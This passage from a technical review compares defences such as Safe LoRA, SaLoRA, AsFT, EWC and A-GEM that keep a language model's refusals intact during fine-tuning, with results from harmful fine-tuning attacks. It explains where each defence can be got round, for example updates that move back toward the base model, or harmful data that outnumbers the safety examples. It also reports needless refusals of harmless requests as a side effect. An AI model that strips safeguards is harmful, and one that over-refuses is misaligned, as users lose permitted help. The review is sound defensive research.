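The first term on the right is the ordinary training loss with its sign reversed, and the last does not depend on the weights. The middle term contains everything the model learned from $A$, but it is too complex to compute, so EWC approximates $p(\theta \mid A)$ with a bell curve centred on the old weights and narrowest for the weights with the largest $F_i$. The logarithm of a bell curve is a squared distance, which gives the penalty. EWC treats each weight separately, so it can miss changes that are harmless individually but damaging together.

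Kirkpatrick and colleagues first trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits in a series of tasks, shuffling the pixels differently for each one. Without a penalty for changing its weights, the network soon forgot the earlier tasks. An equal penalty on every weight reduced forgetting but left the network too little freedom to learn the next task. With EWC, the network learned new tasks and forgot less of the earlier ones. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in a paper of the same title, and EWC again reduced forgetting substantially, though the network learned the new task slightly less well.

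Refusal is a harder case because the Fisher values describe only the aligned model before fine-tuning. Suppose a simplified model refuses with probability $p$ and otherwise complies. The Fisher value for the logit that decides between the two is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.0099 when $p = 0.99$ and 0.25 when $p = 0.5$. If fine-tuning lowers $p$ from 0.99 to 0.5, the model becomes about 25 times as sensitive as the stored value indicates, but the penalty still uses the old value. The gradient from safety examples, by contrast, grows as refusal weakens.

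Choosing the penalty's strength, $\lambda$, is another difficulty. In *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018) describe methods like EWC as rather sensitive to it. If $\lambda$ is too low, the model loses some of its refusal behavior, and if it is too high, the model can't learn the task.

Saving storage is a weak reason to protect the weights instead of replaying safety examples. Kirkpatrick and colleagues object to replay because the number of stored examples grows with the number of tasks, but this hardly matters for safety, which is only one old task. A few hundred refusals also take up far less space than the Fisher values, because a 7-billion-parameter model needs one for each parameter.

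### Projecting after training: Safe LoRA

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, leave training alone and correct the LoRA update afterwards. They start from the difference between the aligned model and the base model, which shows how alignment changed the weights. In each layer that LoRA adapts, the method works as follows:

1. Subtract the base model's weights from the aligned model's to get $V = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{base}}$.
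2. Compute $P = VV^\top / \|V\|_F$, where $\|V\|_F$, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $V$.
3. Take the finished LoRA update $\Delta W$ and compute $P\Delta W$.
4. Compute the cosine between $\Delta W$ and $P\Delta W$, treating each matrix as one long list of numbers. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.
5. If the cosine is below a threshold $\tau$, replace $\Delta W$ with $P\Delta W$. Otherwise, leave the layer as it is.

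Here is a small example:

$$V = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\quad \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\3&0\end{pmatrix},\quad P = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\quad P\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The dot product of the two updates is 1 and their norms are $\sqrt{10}$ and 1, so their cosine is $1/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.32$. The method replaces the update when $\tau = 0.5$, which removes the 3, but keeps the whole update, including the 3, when $\tau = 0.3$.

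In this example, $P$ happens to be a true projection, meaning it keeps some directions unchanged and removes the rest. If $V$ had 0.1 in the corner instead of 1, the cosine would be the same, but $P$ would also shrink the remaining entry to 0.1. If $V$ had a 2 there, $P$ would double the entry. In general, $P$ multiplies the part of the update along each of $V$'s output directions by $\sigma^2/\|V\|_F$, where the singular value $\sigma$ measures how strongly alignment changed that direction. A true projection multiplies only by 0 or 1, so $P$ is a true projection only if $V$'s $k$ nonzero singular values all equal $\sqrt{k}$.

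Hsu and colleagues present $P$ as a fast substitute for the exact projection $V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top$. But the layers they adapted in Llama-2-7B have square weight matrices, so the inverse exists only if $V$ is invertible, and in that case the formula reduces to the identity matrix, which changes nothing. Their tests of the exact version still showed a large effect, perhaps because of rounding error or a truncated inverse. $P$ is better understood as a separate filter that favours the directions in which alignment changed the weights most.

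Safe LoRA also assumes that updates along the alignment directions are safe, but an update can move backwards along them. In the example, an update of $-V$ has a cosine of 1 with its projection, so Safe LoRA would leave it unchanged. Adding it to the aligned weights gives back the base model, which had no refusal training. The method therefore depends on fine-tuning not moving the weights back toward the base model.

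Safe LoRA performed very well in tests by Hsu and colleagues. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and counted an attack as successful if the response contained no refusal keyword. The attack success rate was 3.03% before fine-tuning, 95.76% after fine-tuning with plain LoRA and 3.03% with Safe LoRA. After training on Alpaca, it was 86.67% with plain LoRA and 6.67% with Safe LoRA.

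The first of these results is less impressive than it looks. Hsu and colleagues projected every adapted layer in that test, and the model's score for general conversation returned almost exactly to its original value. Discarding the fine-tuning would have done the same, since the data contained nothing useful to learn. The keyword count also exaggerates the danger in the Alpaca test, where the average harm grade after plain LoRA was only 2.25 on a scale from 1 to 5.

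A third experiment is more informative because the model had a useful task to learn. The data contained 1,000 dialogues to summarize and 100 harmful examples. Plain LoRA raised the summary score from 34% to 50.7%, but also raised attack success to 45.5%. Safe LoRA cut attack success to 8.8% and kept a summary score of 49.8% by projecting only 7 layers, about 11% of those LoRA had adapted. Llama-3-8B-Instruct needed projection in about 35% of the adapted layers, so the right threshold varies by model.

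Safe LoRA's default setting can work well on one model and fail on another. In *CSULoRA*, Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two newer models on 19,000 harmless examples and 1,000 unsafe ones, using $\tau = 0.5$, the default in Safe LoRA's released code. For Google's Gemma-3-4B, attack success was 48.9% with plain LoRA and 4.0% with Safe LoRA. For Llama-3.2-3B, it was 60.6% with plain LoRA and 62.1% with Safe LoRA, so Safe LoRA did not help. They were promoting a rival method and report only one random seed, but a developer who relied on the default would have had the same problem.

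The paper's own method, CSULoRA, replaces the all-or-nothing threshold with gradual shrinking. It keeps only the main directions of $V$, which account for 95% of its squared size, and uses them to build true projections for each layer's inputs and outputs. The part of the update that lies within both sets of directions stays unchanged. Every other part shrinks, and the larger it is relative to the unchanged part, the more it shrinks. In the example above, the method would keep the 1 and reduce the 3 to about 0.43.

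With CSULoRA, attacks succeeded 1.7% of the time on Llama and 1.4% on Gemma. Llama's score on the instruction-following task fell from 83.0% with plain LoRA to 79.2%, still above the 73.6% it had before fine-tuning. Gemma's score rose slightly. These results are strong, but they come from the method's own developers and cover only two small models.

### Projecting during training: SaLoRA

Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, build the restriction into the LoRA layer before training starts. They collect about 300 harmful prompts with safe responses, run them through the aligned model and record each adapted layer's outputs. They then find the 32 directions that account for most of those outputs and put them in the columns of a matrix $U$. The layer computes

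$$h = W'x + (I - UU^\top)BAx,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, $B$ and $A$ are the trainable LoRA matrices, and $W'$ is the original weight matrix with a small correction so that the model starts out unchanged. The factor $I - UU^\top$ is a true projection, and it stays fixed throughout training. Whatever $B$ and $A$ learn, the change they make to the layer's output has no component along the 32 protected directions.

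This is nearly the reverse of Safe LoRA. SaLoRA keeps updates outside the directions it associates with safety, while Safe LoRA keeps them inside the directions it associates with alignment. If both methods picked out the first output direction in the earlier example, Safe LoRA would keep the 1 and remove the 3, and SaLoRA would do the opposite. Safe LoRA derives its directions from changes in weights and SaLoRA from outputs on harmful prompts, so the methods don't strictly contradict each other, but it is hard to believe that both have found "the safety directions" of a model.

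The restriction also makes learning harder, so Li, Si and colleagues start $B$ and $A$ from directions that are active on a sample of the task data. Without this step, SaLoRA did worse than plain LoRA on a set of commonsense reasoning tasks. With it, average accuracy for Llama-2-7B-Chat at LoRA rank 16 was 62.9%, compared with 59.2% for plain LoRA. Preparation took 0.12 hours on one GPU, and training took about three hours.

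In the main experiment, the same model gave no harmful responses before fine-tuning. After one epoch of training on Alpaca, 23.7% of its responses were harmful with plain LoRA, 15.7% with Safe LoRA and 3.5% with SaLoRA. Mistral-7B-Instruct gave harmful responses to 47.8% of the prompts before fine-tuning. That rate rose to 82.5% with plain LoRA and fell to 31.7% with SaLoRA.

SaLoRA had an advantage in this test. Its protected directions came from 70% of the prompts in AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, and the test used the other 30%. The test prompts therefore closely resembled the ones used to find those directions, while Safe LoRA had used no prompts at all. In Marchenko Breneur and colleagues' experiment, SaLoRA left attack success at 40.6% for Llama and 54.6% for Gemma, and the Gemma rate was higher than with plain LoRA. That experiment was harder because some of the training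 data was harmful, and SaLoRA had only 64 safety examples. Even so, the method's success with harmless training data may not carry over to data that is partly harmful.

### Penalizing along a direction: AsFT

Anchoring Safety in Fine-Tuning (AsFT) starts from the same weight difference as Safe LoRA but uses it during training. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AsFT*, object that Safe LoRA corrects some layers and not others after the model has learned to use them together, which can hurt task performance. They add a penalty to the loss instead:

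$$L_{\text{AsFT}} = L_{\text{user}} + \lambda\,\|C_\perp \Delta W\|^2.$$

$C_\perp$ removes the part of the update that lies along the alignment direction, so the penalty applies only to the remainder. In the earlier example, the component of 1 along that direction would add no penalty, and the remaining component of 3 would add $9\lambda$ to the loss. Because the penalty applies during training, the optimizer may still reach another solution to the task. An update of $-V$ would also add no penalty, so AsFT has the same gap as Safe LoRA.

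Yang and colleagues support the idea by moving models' weights in different directions and measuring how far the weights can move before safety fails. Llama-2's weights could move about 13 times as far along the alignment direction as along a direction derived from harmful fine-tuning. The ratio was about 44 for Qwen-2 and about 67 for Gemma-2. The researchers describe the safe region as a narrow basin, long in one direction and steep-sided in another.

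Yang and colleagues also found that harmful fine-tuning moves the weights almost exactly perpendicular to the alignment direction, with a cosine of about 0.0006. This is weaker evidence because almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with billions of dimensions. Their random directions had a cosine of only 0.008. Harmless task learning is probably close to perpendicular too, in which case penalizing perpendicular movement restricts most of what the model learns and works much like a limit on total movement. They did find that penalizing movement *along* the alignment direction fails to reduce harm, but we would expect that whether the perpendicular penalty targets harmful changes or just limits total movement. A penalty on all movement would have been a better control.

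The method seems easy to tune, since values of $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 10 reduced harmful answers without lowering accuracy much. Yang and colleagues also report that it gave better safety than mixing in their tests with harmful data.

### Projecting gradients: A-GEM

Averaged Gradient Episodic Memory (A-GEM) is on the border between protecting the weights and adding safety examples. Chaudhry and colleagues designed it for networks that learn a series of tasks while storing a few examples from each. In Alssum and colleagues' version for refusal, the stored examples are harmful requests with refusals. Each update has four steps:

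1. Compute the gradient $g_{\text{user}}$ on a batch of the user's data.
2. Compute the gradient $g_{\text{safe}}$ on a random batch of stored safety examples.
3. If $g_{\text{user}}^\top g_{\text{safe}} \ge 0$, update the weights with $g_{\text{user}}$ as usual.
4. If it is negative, the update would make refusal worse, so replace the gradient with

$$\tilde g = g_{\text{user}} - \frac{g_{\text{user}}^\top g_{\text{safe}}}{g_{\text{safe}}^\top g_{\text{safe}}}\,g_{\text{safe}}.$$

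For instance, if $g_{\text{user}} = (2, -1)$ and $g_{\text{safe}} = (0, 1)$, their dot product is $-1$ and the new gradient is $(2, 0)$. The model keeps learning the task in the first direction and stops moving in the second, where the task and refusal conflict.

An earlier method, GEM, enforced a separate constraint for every old task and solved an optimization problem at each step. A-GEM averages the old tasks into one constraint, which makes it much faster. When safety is the only old task, that difference mostly disappears, though A-GEM still draws only a small batch of examples at each step.

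Unlike EWC, A-GEM measures the conflict again at every update, so its information doesn't go out of date. Alssum and colleagues write that the projection formally ensures that the loss on the stored examples does not rise, but this holds only for very small steps and for the stored examples in the current batch. Common optimizers also rescale each weight's gradient before applying it, which can bring back some of the movement that the projection removed.

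A-GEM also makes less use of the safety examples than mixing does, because it uses them only to block harmful changes to the weights and never trains the model on them. If many slightly imperfect steps weaken refusal, A-GEM has no way to restore it, whereas mixing would strengthen it again using the same examples and no projection.

### The advocates' argument

The usual argument for protecting the weights starts with the drawbacks of adding safety examples. Yang and colleagues say that methods based on added examples depend on high-quality datasets, which are expensive and prone to bias. Hsu and colleagues add that these methods work well only with enough examples, and that the number needed grows with the amount of task data. The objection about expense is weak, because Pham and colleagues produced refusals cheaply. Bias is a more serious concern, because cheap examples may all come from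 the same language model and cover the same familiar topics.

Outsiders rarely have the original alignment data, but for many public models they can download both the aligned and the base weights. Yang and colleagues suggest that the difference between the two contains all of the developer's alignment work. Protecting it might therefore preserve refusals that no substitute dataset would cover. This is a better version of the argument, but the difference also contains everything the model learned about following instructions and holding a conversation, and neither Safe LoRA nor AsFT separates that from safety.

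Protecting the weights also avoids mixing safety examples into the task data. With 5% safety data, this is a small advantage. It matters more when there is very little task data, since adding 250 safety examples to 100 medical questions would make refusal the main subject of training. But protection can also reduce task performance, because it may block directions that the task needs.

The most interesting claim is that protecting the weights should preserve safety even when the user's data trains the model against it. An attacker can outweigh refusals mixed into the fine-tuning data by supplying more harmful data, but no amount of harmful data changes frozen layers. Safe LoRA applies its projection after training, so training on the user's data cannot compensate for it, and a company could apply it to every customer's finished model without inspecting the data. The claim does not extend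 to EWC and AsFT, which rely on penalties that a strong enough training signal from the user's data can outweigh.

Freezing the safety layers doesn't guarantee that a model's behaviour will stay the same, however. Li, Yao and colleagues also tested SPPFT on 1,000 harmless examples with some harmful ones added. With 50 harmful examples, Llama-2-chat answered 7.9% of harmful questions, compared with 26.0% after full fine-tuning. With 200, it answered 68.3%, and Phi-3 answered 78.8%. The safety layers in both models were unchanged, but the layers around them had changed enough to make the models comply.

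### What each method needs

Hsu and colleagues call Safe LoRA "data-free", and Yang and colleagues also set out to build a data-free method. The standard versions of both find their directions from the weights alone, but some other parameter-protection methods need data. EWC needs safety examples to compute its Fisher values, SaLoRA needs them to find its protected directions, and A-GEM needs them at every update. A developer who has collected such examples could also add them to the training data. SPPFT needs harmful questions to find its layers, but it doesn't need refusals to go with them. Even Safe LoRA needs harmful test requests in practice, because a developer can't tell whether a threshold works without trying some.

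The methods that avoid safety examples need the base model's weights, which aren't always public. Li, Yao and colleagues could not examine the base version of Phi-3 because its developer had not released it. Hsu and colleagues found that an aligned model fine-tuned on a few harmful examples can stand in for the base model, and a variant of AsFT finds harmful directions from harmful data, but both alternatives require extra data.

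| Method | Base weights | Safety data | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPPFT | No | Harmful and ordinary questions, plus harmless ones that look dangerous; no refusals | Short test runs to find the layers |
| EWC | No | Safety examples, before training | A gradient pass over the examples, then a penalty at each update |
| Safe LoRA | Yes | None, except to choose the threshold | A few matrix products per layer after training |
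| CSULoRA | Yes | None | A matrix decomposition per layer after training |
| SaLoRA | No | About 300 harmful prompts with safe responses, before training | A pass over the prompts and some task data, then a matrix decomposition per layer |
| AsFT | Yes, or harmful data in a variant | None in the standard version | A penalty at each update |
| A-GEM | No | Stored safety examples, throughout training | A second gradient at each update |

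## Results when both approaches are run under one protocol

Researchers who propose a method usually run the tests that support it, and each group picks its own models, data and judge. Alssum and colleagues, who were not proposing a new method, used a single setup to test existing methods from continual learning, the study of how to train a model on a series of tasks without losing what it learned from earlier ones.

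### The setup

Alssum and colleagues simulated a company that aligns a model and then fine-tunes it for a customer. They aligned the base version of Llama-2-7B on 10,000 examples from WildJailbreak, a publicly available safety dataset. Half were harmful requests with detailed refusals, and half were harmless requests that look dangerous. They then fine-tuned this model with LoRA for three epochs on 5,000 maths problems from GSM8K, 5,000 film reviews from SST2 or 10,000 Python programming tasks.

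Methods that use safety examples during fine-tuning were given 5% safety examples, or 250 for maths and reviews and 500 for programming. In the version with harmful data, 10% of the training set were harmful requests with compliant answers from BeaverTails. Llama Guard 3 judged the model's answers to three public sets of harmful requests, and the attack success rate (ASR) is the average over the three.

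Besides EWC, A-GEM and DER, the comparison included three methods that are new here:

- Learning without Forgetting (LwF) adds a penalty when the model's last hidden state on the user's prompts moves away from the aligned model's.
- Refresh Learning replays safety examples, but before each update it takes a small, noisy step that raises the loss, to stop the model from memorizing the old examples.
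- MagMax merges two models after training by keeping, for each weight, whichever of the aligned and fine-tuned values lies further from the base model's.

### Harmless data

Each cell shows the ASR and then the task score, both in percent. The programming score is the share of problems the model solved on its first attempt in HumanEval, a standard coding test with 164 problems.

| Method | Safety examples used during fine-tuning | Maths | Film reviews | Programming |
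|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | No | 66.0 / 24.8 | 6.2 / 95.4 | 46.4 / 20.7 |
| EWC | No, only beforehand | 44.8 / 23.8 | 1.6 / 92.2 | 8.7 / 8.5 |
| MagMax | No | 16.0 / 22.8 | 2.2 / 90.4 | 9.3 / 14.6 |
| LwF | No | 2.7 / 20.4 | 2.1 / 94.5 | 4.3 / 18.9 |
| A-GEM | Yes | 0.9 / 22.6 | 1.6 / 95.4 | 0.4 / 20.7 |
| DER | Yes | 0.5 / 22.0 | 0.7 / 94.4 | 0.5 / 18.9 |
| Refresh Learning | Yes | 0.2 / 22.0 | 0.2 / 87.3 | 0.0 / 20.1 |

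EWC preserved safety least when the model was fine-tuned on maths, where it still answered 44.8% of harmful requests. The model was safer after fine-tuning on programming, but it solved only 14 of the 164 problems, compared with 34 after plain fine-tuning. Alssum and colleagues kept their training settings the same across tasks. If those settings included the strength of EWC's penalty, it was probably too weak for maths and too strong for programming.

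The three methods that used safety examples throughout training all kept the ASR at 1.6% or lower. A-GEM did this without training on those examples, and its scores on reviews and programming still matched those of plain fine-tuning. With harmless data, access to safety examples at every update therefore seems to matter most. Whether the method replayed them or used them to restrict weight changes made little difference.

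Most of the gaps in the maths scores are too small to interpret. For example, plain fine-tuning solved 124 of 500 test problems and DER solved 110, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Refresh Learning's drop on film reviews, from 95.4% to 87.3% of 1,000 reviews, is too large to dismiss as chance.

The table leaves out ordinary mixing (tested under the name SafeInstr) and Safe LoRA, the two methods a developer would probably want to compare first. Alssum and colleagues tested both only with harmful data. The gap between 44.8% and 0.5% is therefore between a weight penalty and logit matching, and doesn't show how ordinary mixing performs.

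Ordinary mixing would probably have beaten EWC on maths too. It held the ASR to 5.8% when 10% of the data was harmful, and plain fine-tuning, DER and A-GEM all had lower ASRs without the harmful examples. By the same reasoning, Safe LoRA would probably have beaten EWC as well. But these results don't show how close Safe LoRA would have come to mixing on harmless data, which is the comparison that matters most to users like the hospital with checked records.

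### Data with harmful examples

For the harder test, Alssum and colleagues kept the three methods that had best balanced safety and task performance, and added SafeInstr, Safe LoRA and Lisa.

| Method | Maths | Film reviews | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 76.7 / 22.4 | 78.3 / 94.5 | 86.9 / 20.1 |
| SafeInstr (ordinary mixing) | 5.8 / 21.4 | 6.4 / 94.7 | 7.2 / 19.5 |
| DER | 2.3 / 20.8 | 5.9 / 94.3 | 1.7 / 19.5 |
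| Lisa | 1.8 / 20.0 | 6.6 / 95.1 | 1.2 / 17.1 |
| A-GEM | 16.6 / 20.6 | 15.0 / 94.6 | 6.8 / 17.7 |
| Safe LoRA | 24.4 / 23.0 | 72.4 / 94.7 | 35.5 / 18.3 |
| LwF | 2.7 / 20.4 | 2.1 / 94.5 | 4.3 / 18.3 |

Ordinary mixing was much safer than Safe LoRA on every task, and neither method clearly performed better on the tasks themselves. Safe LoRA solved eight more of the 500 maths problems and two fewer of the 164 programming problems.

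On film reviews, Safe LoRA's 72.4% is close to the 78.3% for plain fine-tuning, which suggests that it was barely active there. The cause could be its threshold, which Alssum and colleagues don't give. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues had already found that one threshold could work on one model and fail on another. A developer who tuned the threshold for each task might get better results, though the improvement would have to be large to match mixing.

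A-GEM lost much of its advantage once the data contained harmful examples. On maths, its ASR rose from 0.9% to 16.6%. We would expect this, because A-GEM can't restore refusals that it has failed to protect. DER, which does train on its stored examples, stayed at 2.3%, a few points below ordinary mixing. Matching logits thus seems to have helped, but ordinary mixing already provided most of the improvement over plain fine-tuning.

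LwF looks as good as DER in this table, but I would not rely on its figures when choosing a method.

LwF's three attack success rates are identical to those for harmless data, as are two of its three task scores. Separate training runs on different data would very rarely produce such matches, so one set of results may have been copied into the wrong table. Even a reliable result would not be evidence for protecting weights, because LwF constrains representations.

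### More harmful examples, fewer safety examples

Alssum and colleagues then raised the fraction of harmful examples in the maths task for DER, Lisa and LwF. They kept the total amount of training data fixed, so more harmful examples meant fewer maths problems.

| Method | None harmful | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0 / 24.8 | 76.7 / 22.4 | 83.3 / 22.0 | 84.8 / 21.4 |
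| DER | 0.5 / 22.0 | 2.3 / 20.8 | 3.5 / 20.0 | 4.8 / 20.6 |
| Lisa | 0 / 19.6 | 1.8 / 20.0 | 3.9 / 19.0 | 7.1 / 18.6 |
| LwF | 2.8 / 20.4 | 2.7 / 20.4 | 55.6 / 18.2 | 59.9 / 19.6 |

At the highest fraction, there were about 1,500 harmful examples and 250 safety examples, and DER still held the ASR to 4.8%. This is some evidence against the argument, made by advocates of protecting the weights, that an attacker can defeat safety examples by outnumbering them. However, DER is a stronger form of replay than ordinary mixing, which this test did not include.

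LwF's jump from 2.7% to 55.6% is another reason for caution. If the 10% figure really belongs to a run on harmless data, LwF may have started to fail much earlier than it appears to in the table.

Cutting the safety examples from 250 to 50, or from 5% to 1% of the task data, raised ASR only slightly. With 10% harmful data, DER's ASR rose from 2.3% to 3.5% and Lisa's from 1.8% to 3.1%. In this one comparison, DER with 50 examples was safer than ordinary mixing with 250.

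The low rates came with more needless refusals. On three tests of harmless requests that look dangerous, plain fine-tuning refused about 1%, DER between 8.9% and 16.1% depending on the task, and Lisa between 8.5% and 23.5%. Half of the original alignment data had taught the model to answer dangerous-looking requests helpfully, but DER's stored set contains only refusals, so replaying it does nothing to preserve that behavior. Adding some of the helpful answers to the stored set would be an obvious thing to try.

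DER also worked on two other models, apparently again with 10% harmful data. On maths, it cut the ASR from 83.7% to 7.1% for Mistral-7B and from 78.8% to 4.0% for Gemma-2B, with task scores close to or above plain fine-tuning. Lisa was less consistent. It cut Gemma's ASR to 0.6% but lost almost a third of the maths score, and Mistral's ASR was still 19.5%. This test did not include EWC or Safe LoRA, so the evidence against them in *Unforgotten Safety* comes from one model.

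### Where the replayed examples came from

DER's stored examples came from the same WildJailbreak data used to align the model, and the examples for ordinary mixing probably did too. This favours replay in the comparison, because outsiders rarely have a model's alignment data.

The advantage is more unfair to some methods than to others. EWC's Fisher values presumably came from the same data, yet EWC still did badly. The source of the examples matters more in the comparison with Safe LoRA, which used no safety examples during training.

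In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) show how much the source of the safety examples matters. They fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models on five harmless tasks, with safety examples from different sources making up 10% of the training data. One model, OLMo 2, has public training data, so they could also test its original alignment examples. The table gives the average percentage of harmful answers over the five tasks.

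| Model | No mixing | BeaverTails | Aegis | Original data | Model's own examples, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 0.95 | 14.01 | 2.53 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 | 6.28 | 31.60 | 3.62 | – | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5 | 16.41 | 42.21 | 11.78 | – | 10.70 |
| Mistral | 45.54 | 43.42 | 12.81 | – | 13.68 |

Aegis and BeaverTails are both public safety datasets. Mixing in BeaverTails made three of the four models far less safe than adding no safety data did, so a developer who chooses the wrong safety dataset can do real harm. On OLMo 2, the original data worked better than either public dataset, but the model had lost so little safety that this result is weak evidence of how well original data would repair serious damage.

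The results in the last column are encouraging for outsiders. Fang and colleagues had each model write and answer its own safety-related requests, then used a second model to find the unsafe answers and replace them with safe ones. For Llama 3, nearly all of the reduction in harmful responses came from these corrections. With the raw answers, 5.91% of responses were harmful, hardly better than with no mixing. Dropping the unsafe answers only lowered the rate to 4.99%, so examples the model already handled well added little. Correcting the unsafe answers lowered it to 0.58%.

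Another reason to doubt that the results of Alssum and colleagues carry over directly to commercial models is that their model learned refusal from only 10,000 examples. Training it on harmless maths data raised its ASR to 66.0%, while Vishnubhotla and colleagues saw a rise of less than two points when they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama on the same dataset. Replay has more room to help a model with so little safety training, and 250 examples are a much larger share of that training.

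### SafeAnchor: projection with replay in reserve

The two approaches can also work together. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct on medicine, law and programming in turn, with 5,000 examples each. (Replay over a series of tasks is also the subject of *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026).) Their method has four parts:

1. Before training, compute gradients on 500 safety examples from BeaverTails and find the few directions in each layer's LoRA weights that account for 90% of the Fisher information. On average there were about eight.
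2. During training, replace each task gradient $g$ with
$$\hat g = g - (1-\alpha)\,\Pi g,$$
where $\Pi$ projects onto those directions. The number $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and is smaller in layers that matter more for safety, so those layers get stricter protection.
3. Add a penalty when the model's outputs on the safety prompts move away from its outputs before the current field.
4. After each field, test refusal on 200 harmful requests. If it has fallen by more than 5%, train for 200 more updates on a mix of safety examples and task data.

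SafeAnchor combines parameter protection, an output constraint and replay, all of which need safety examples. It recomputes the protected directions after training on each field.

The safety score in the next table is the average of scores for refusing harmful requests, truthfulness and freedom from social bias. Higher is better. Each cell gives the safety score and then the average task score after fine-tuning on all three fields, over five random seeds.

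| Method | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 91.4 / 38.2 | 88.7 / 40.5 |
| Plain LoRA | 43.6 / 62.7 | 39.2 / 65.3 |
| EWC | 52.1 / 59.4 | 48.8 / 62.1 |
| Safe LoRA | 61.3 / 57.8 | 57.6 / 60.4 |
| Mixing, 10% BeaverTails | 64.8 / 60.9 | 61.2 / 63.1 |
| SafeGrad | 67.4 / 59.2 | 63.8 / 61.7 |
| SafeAnchor | 85.2 / 61.4 | 82.6 / 63.8 |

Mixing beat EWC and Safe LoRA on both safety and task performance, for both models. SafeGrad, which removes the part of a task gradient that conflicts with safety, was slightly safer than mixing but did worse on the tasks. SafeAnchor scored far higher than all of them on safety. After fine-tuning on medicine alone, its lead over mixing on Llama was smaller (89.8 versus 82.5), so repeated fine-tuning accounts for much of its lead.

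To see which parts mattered, Guo, Wu and Yiu added them one at a time on Llama:

| Configuration | Safety | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 43.6 | 62.7 |
| Find the directions but don't project | 44.2 | 62.5 |
| Full projection ($\alpha = 0$) | 79.6 | 58.3 |
| Adaptive projection | 82.4 | 60.8 |
| Plus the output penalty | 83.7 | 61.1 |
| Plus triggered replay | 85.2 | 61.4 |

Projection accounts for 38.8 of the 41.6 points gained, the output penalty for 1.3 and replay for 1.5. This is the best result for parameter protection in any of these comparisons. But the order of the test limits what it shows about replay, because projection had already prevented most of the damage, so replay ran only three times in the 15 rounds of fine-tuning. The experiment did not include a run with the penalty and replay but no projection, which would show how much they could do without it.

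The table's step to adaptive projection is odd because it lets through more of the gradient that supposedly damages safety, yet the safety score rose by 2.8 points. The scores also need some care because Guo, Wu and Yiu use 91.4 both as Llama's initial average score and as its initial refusal rate in the test that triggers replay. These are different measures that would match only by coincidence. If they were the same measure, every run should have ended above the trigger level of 86.8, but the final average was 85.2.

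The mixing baseline may also have been weaker than necessary. Its examples came from BeaverTails, which made most models less safe when Fang and colleagues mixed it in at the same 10%. Mixing improved safety here, so either the examples were better selected or the setups differ in some other way, but Guo, Wu and Yiu don't describe how they chose the examples. Mixing trains directly on the dataset's answers, including any poor ones. SafeAnchor also used BeaverTails, but its output penalty uses only the prompts and compares the model with its own earlier outputs, so poor answers can't affect that part. A fairer baseline would have used clean refusals or the model's own corrected answers.

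### EWC over a series of tasks

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) also tested EWC in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*. They fine-tuned three aligned models on general instructions, maths, medical questions and reading comprehension in turn. Their method skips training examples with unusually large gradients and keeps about a fifth of the data. As a control, they trained on randomly chosen examples. The table gives ASR in percent, and the AdvBench rows are averages over the stages of training.

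| Model and test | Plain fine-tuning | EWC | Random examples | Selected examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, AdvBench | 36.7 | 17.4 | 31.1 | 10.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AdvBench | 44.2 | 40.2 | 31.9 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, AdvBench | 16.6 | 14.1 | 11.8 | 6.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HarmBench | 27.8 | 31.0 | 17.2 | 5.0 |

Bach and colleagues write that EWC "notably worsens safety" on Llama-3.1, but the AdvBench figures they cite, 40.2% against 44.2%, show a small improvement. EWC did worse than plain fine-tuning on HarmBench, a broader set of attacks, but only by 3.2 points, and its standard deviation there was 6.7. Overall, EWC seems to have made no clear difference on Llama-3.1 and to have helped substantially on Qwen2.5.

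The random control is stronger evidence against EWC. Training on random examples, which makes no attempt to protect safety, gave a lower ASR than EWC in three of the four rows. When Bach and colleagues changed the order of the tasks for Llama-3.1, random examples gave the lower ASR in one order (7.8% against 15.5% for EWC), and EWC gave the lower ASR in the other (12.8% against 15.5% for random examples).

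These results don't settle how well EWC can protect refusal. In Bach and colleagues' tests, EWC's average task scores were within a point of plain fine-tuning on all three models, which suggests a weak penalty, but they don't report its strength. They describe EWC as protecting the weights that matter for tasks, in a setting that assumes no safety data. The Fisher values therefore probably came from the earlier tasks, in which case they didn't measure which weights matter for refusal. Guo, Wu and Yiu recomputed the values for each field, which raises the same doubt. Only Alssum and colleagues clearly treated safety as the task to protect, and they appear to have tried only one penalty strength. None of the three groups compared EWC with ordinary mixing during fine-tuning on harmless data, with both methods tuned and given the same safety examples.

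## Results when the training data contains harmful examples

Most published experiments in which another method outperformed mixing used training data that was partly harmful. Alssum and colleagues also used partly harmful data but found the opposite. Ordinary mixing held the attack success rate (ASR) to about 6%, and Safe LoRA did much worse. The researchers who reported better results than mixing were introducing their own methods and ran mixing as one of several baselines. The strength of their evidence depends on how many safety examples the mixing baseline had and what was in them.

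### How many safety examples the baseline had

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat for 10 epochs on 1,000 examples, including 100 harmful requests with compliant answers. They compared AsFT, which penalizes weight changes that depart from the alignment direction, with plain LoRA, Safe LoRA and mixing in safety examples (under the name SafeInstr). *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested a newer method, GuardSpace, in the same setup.

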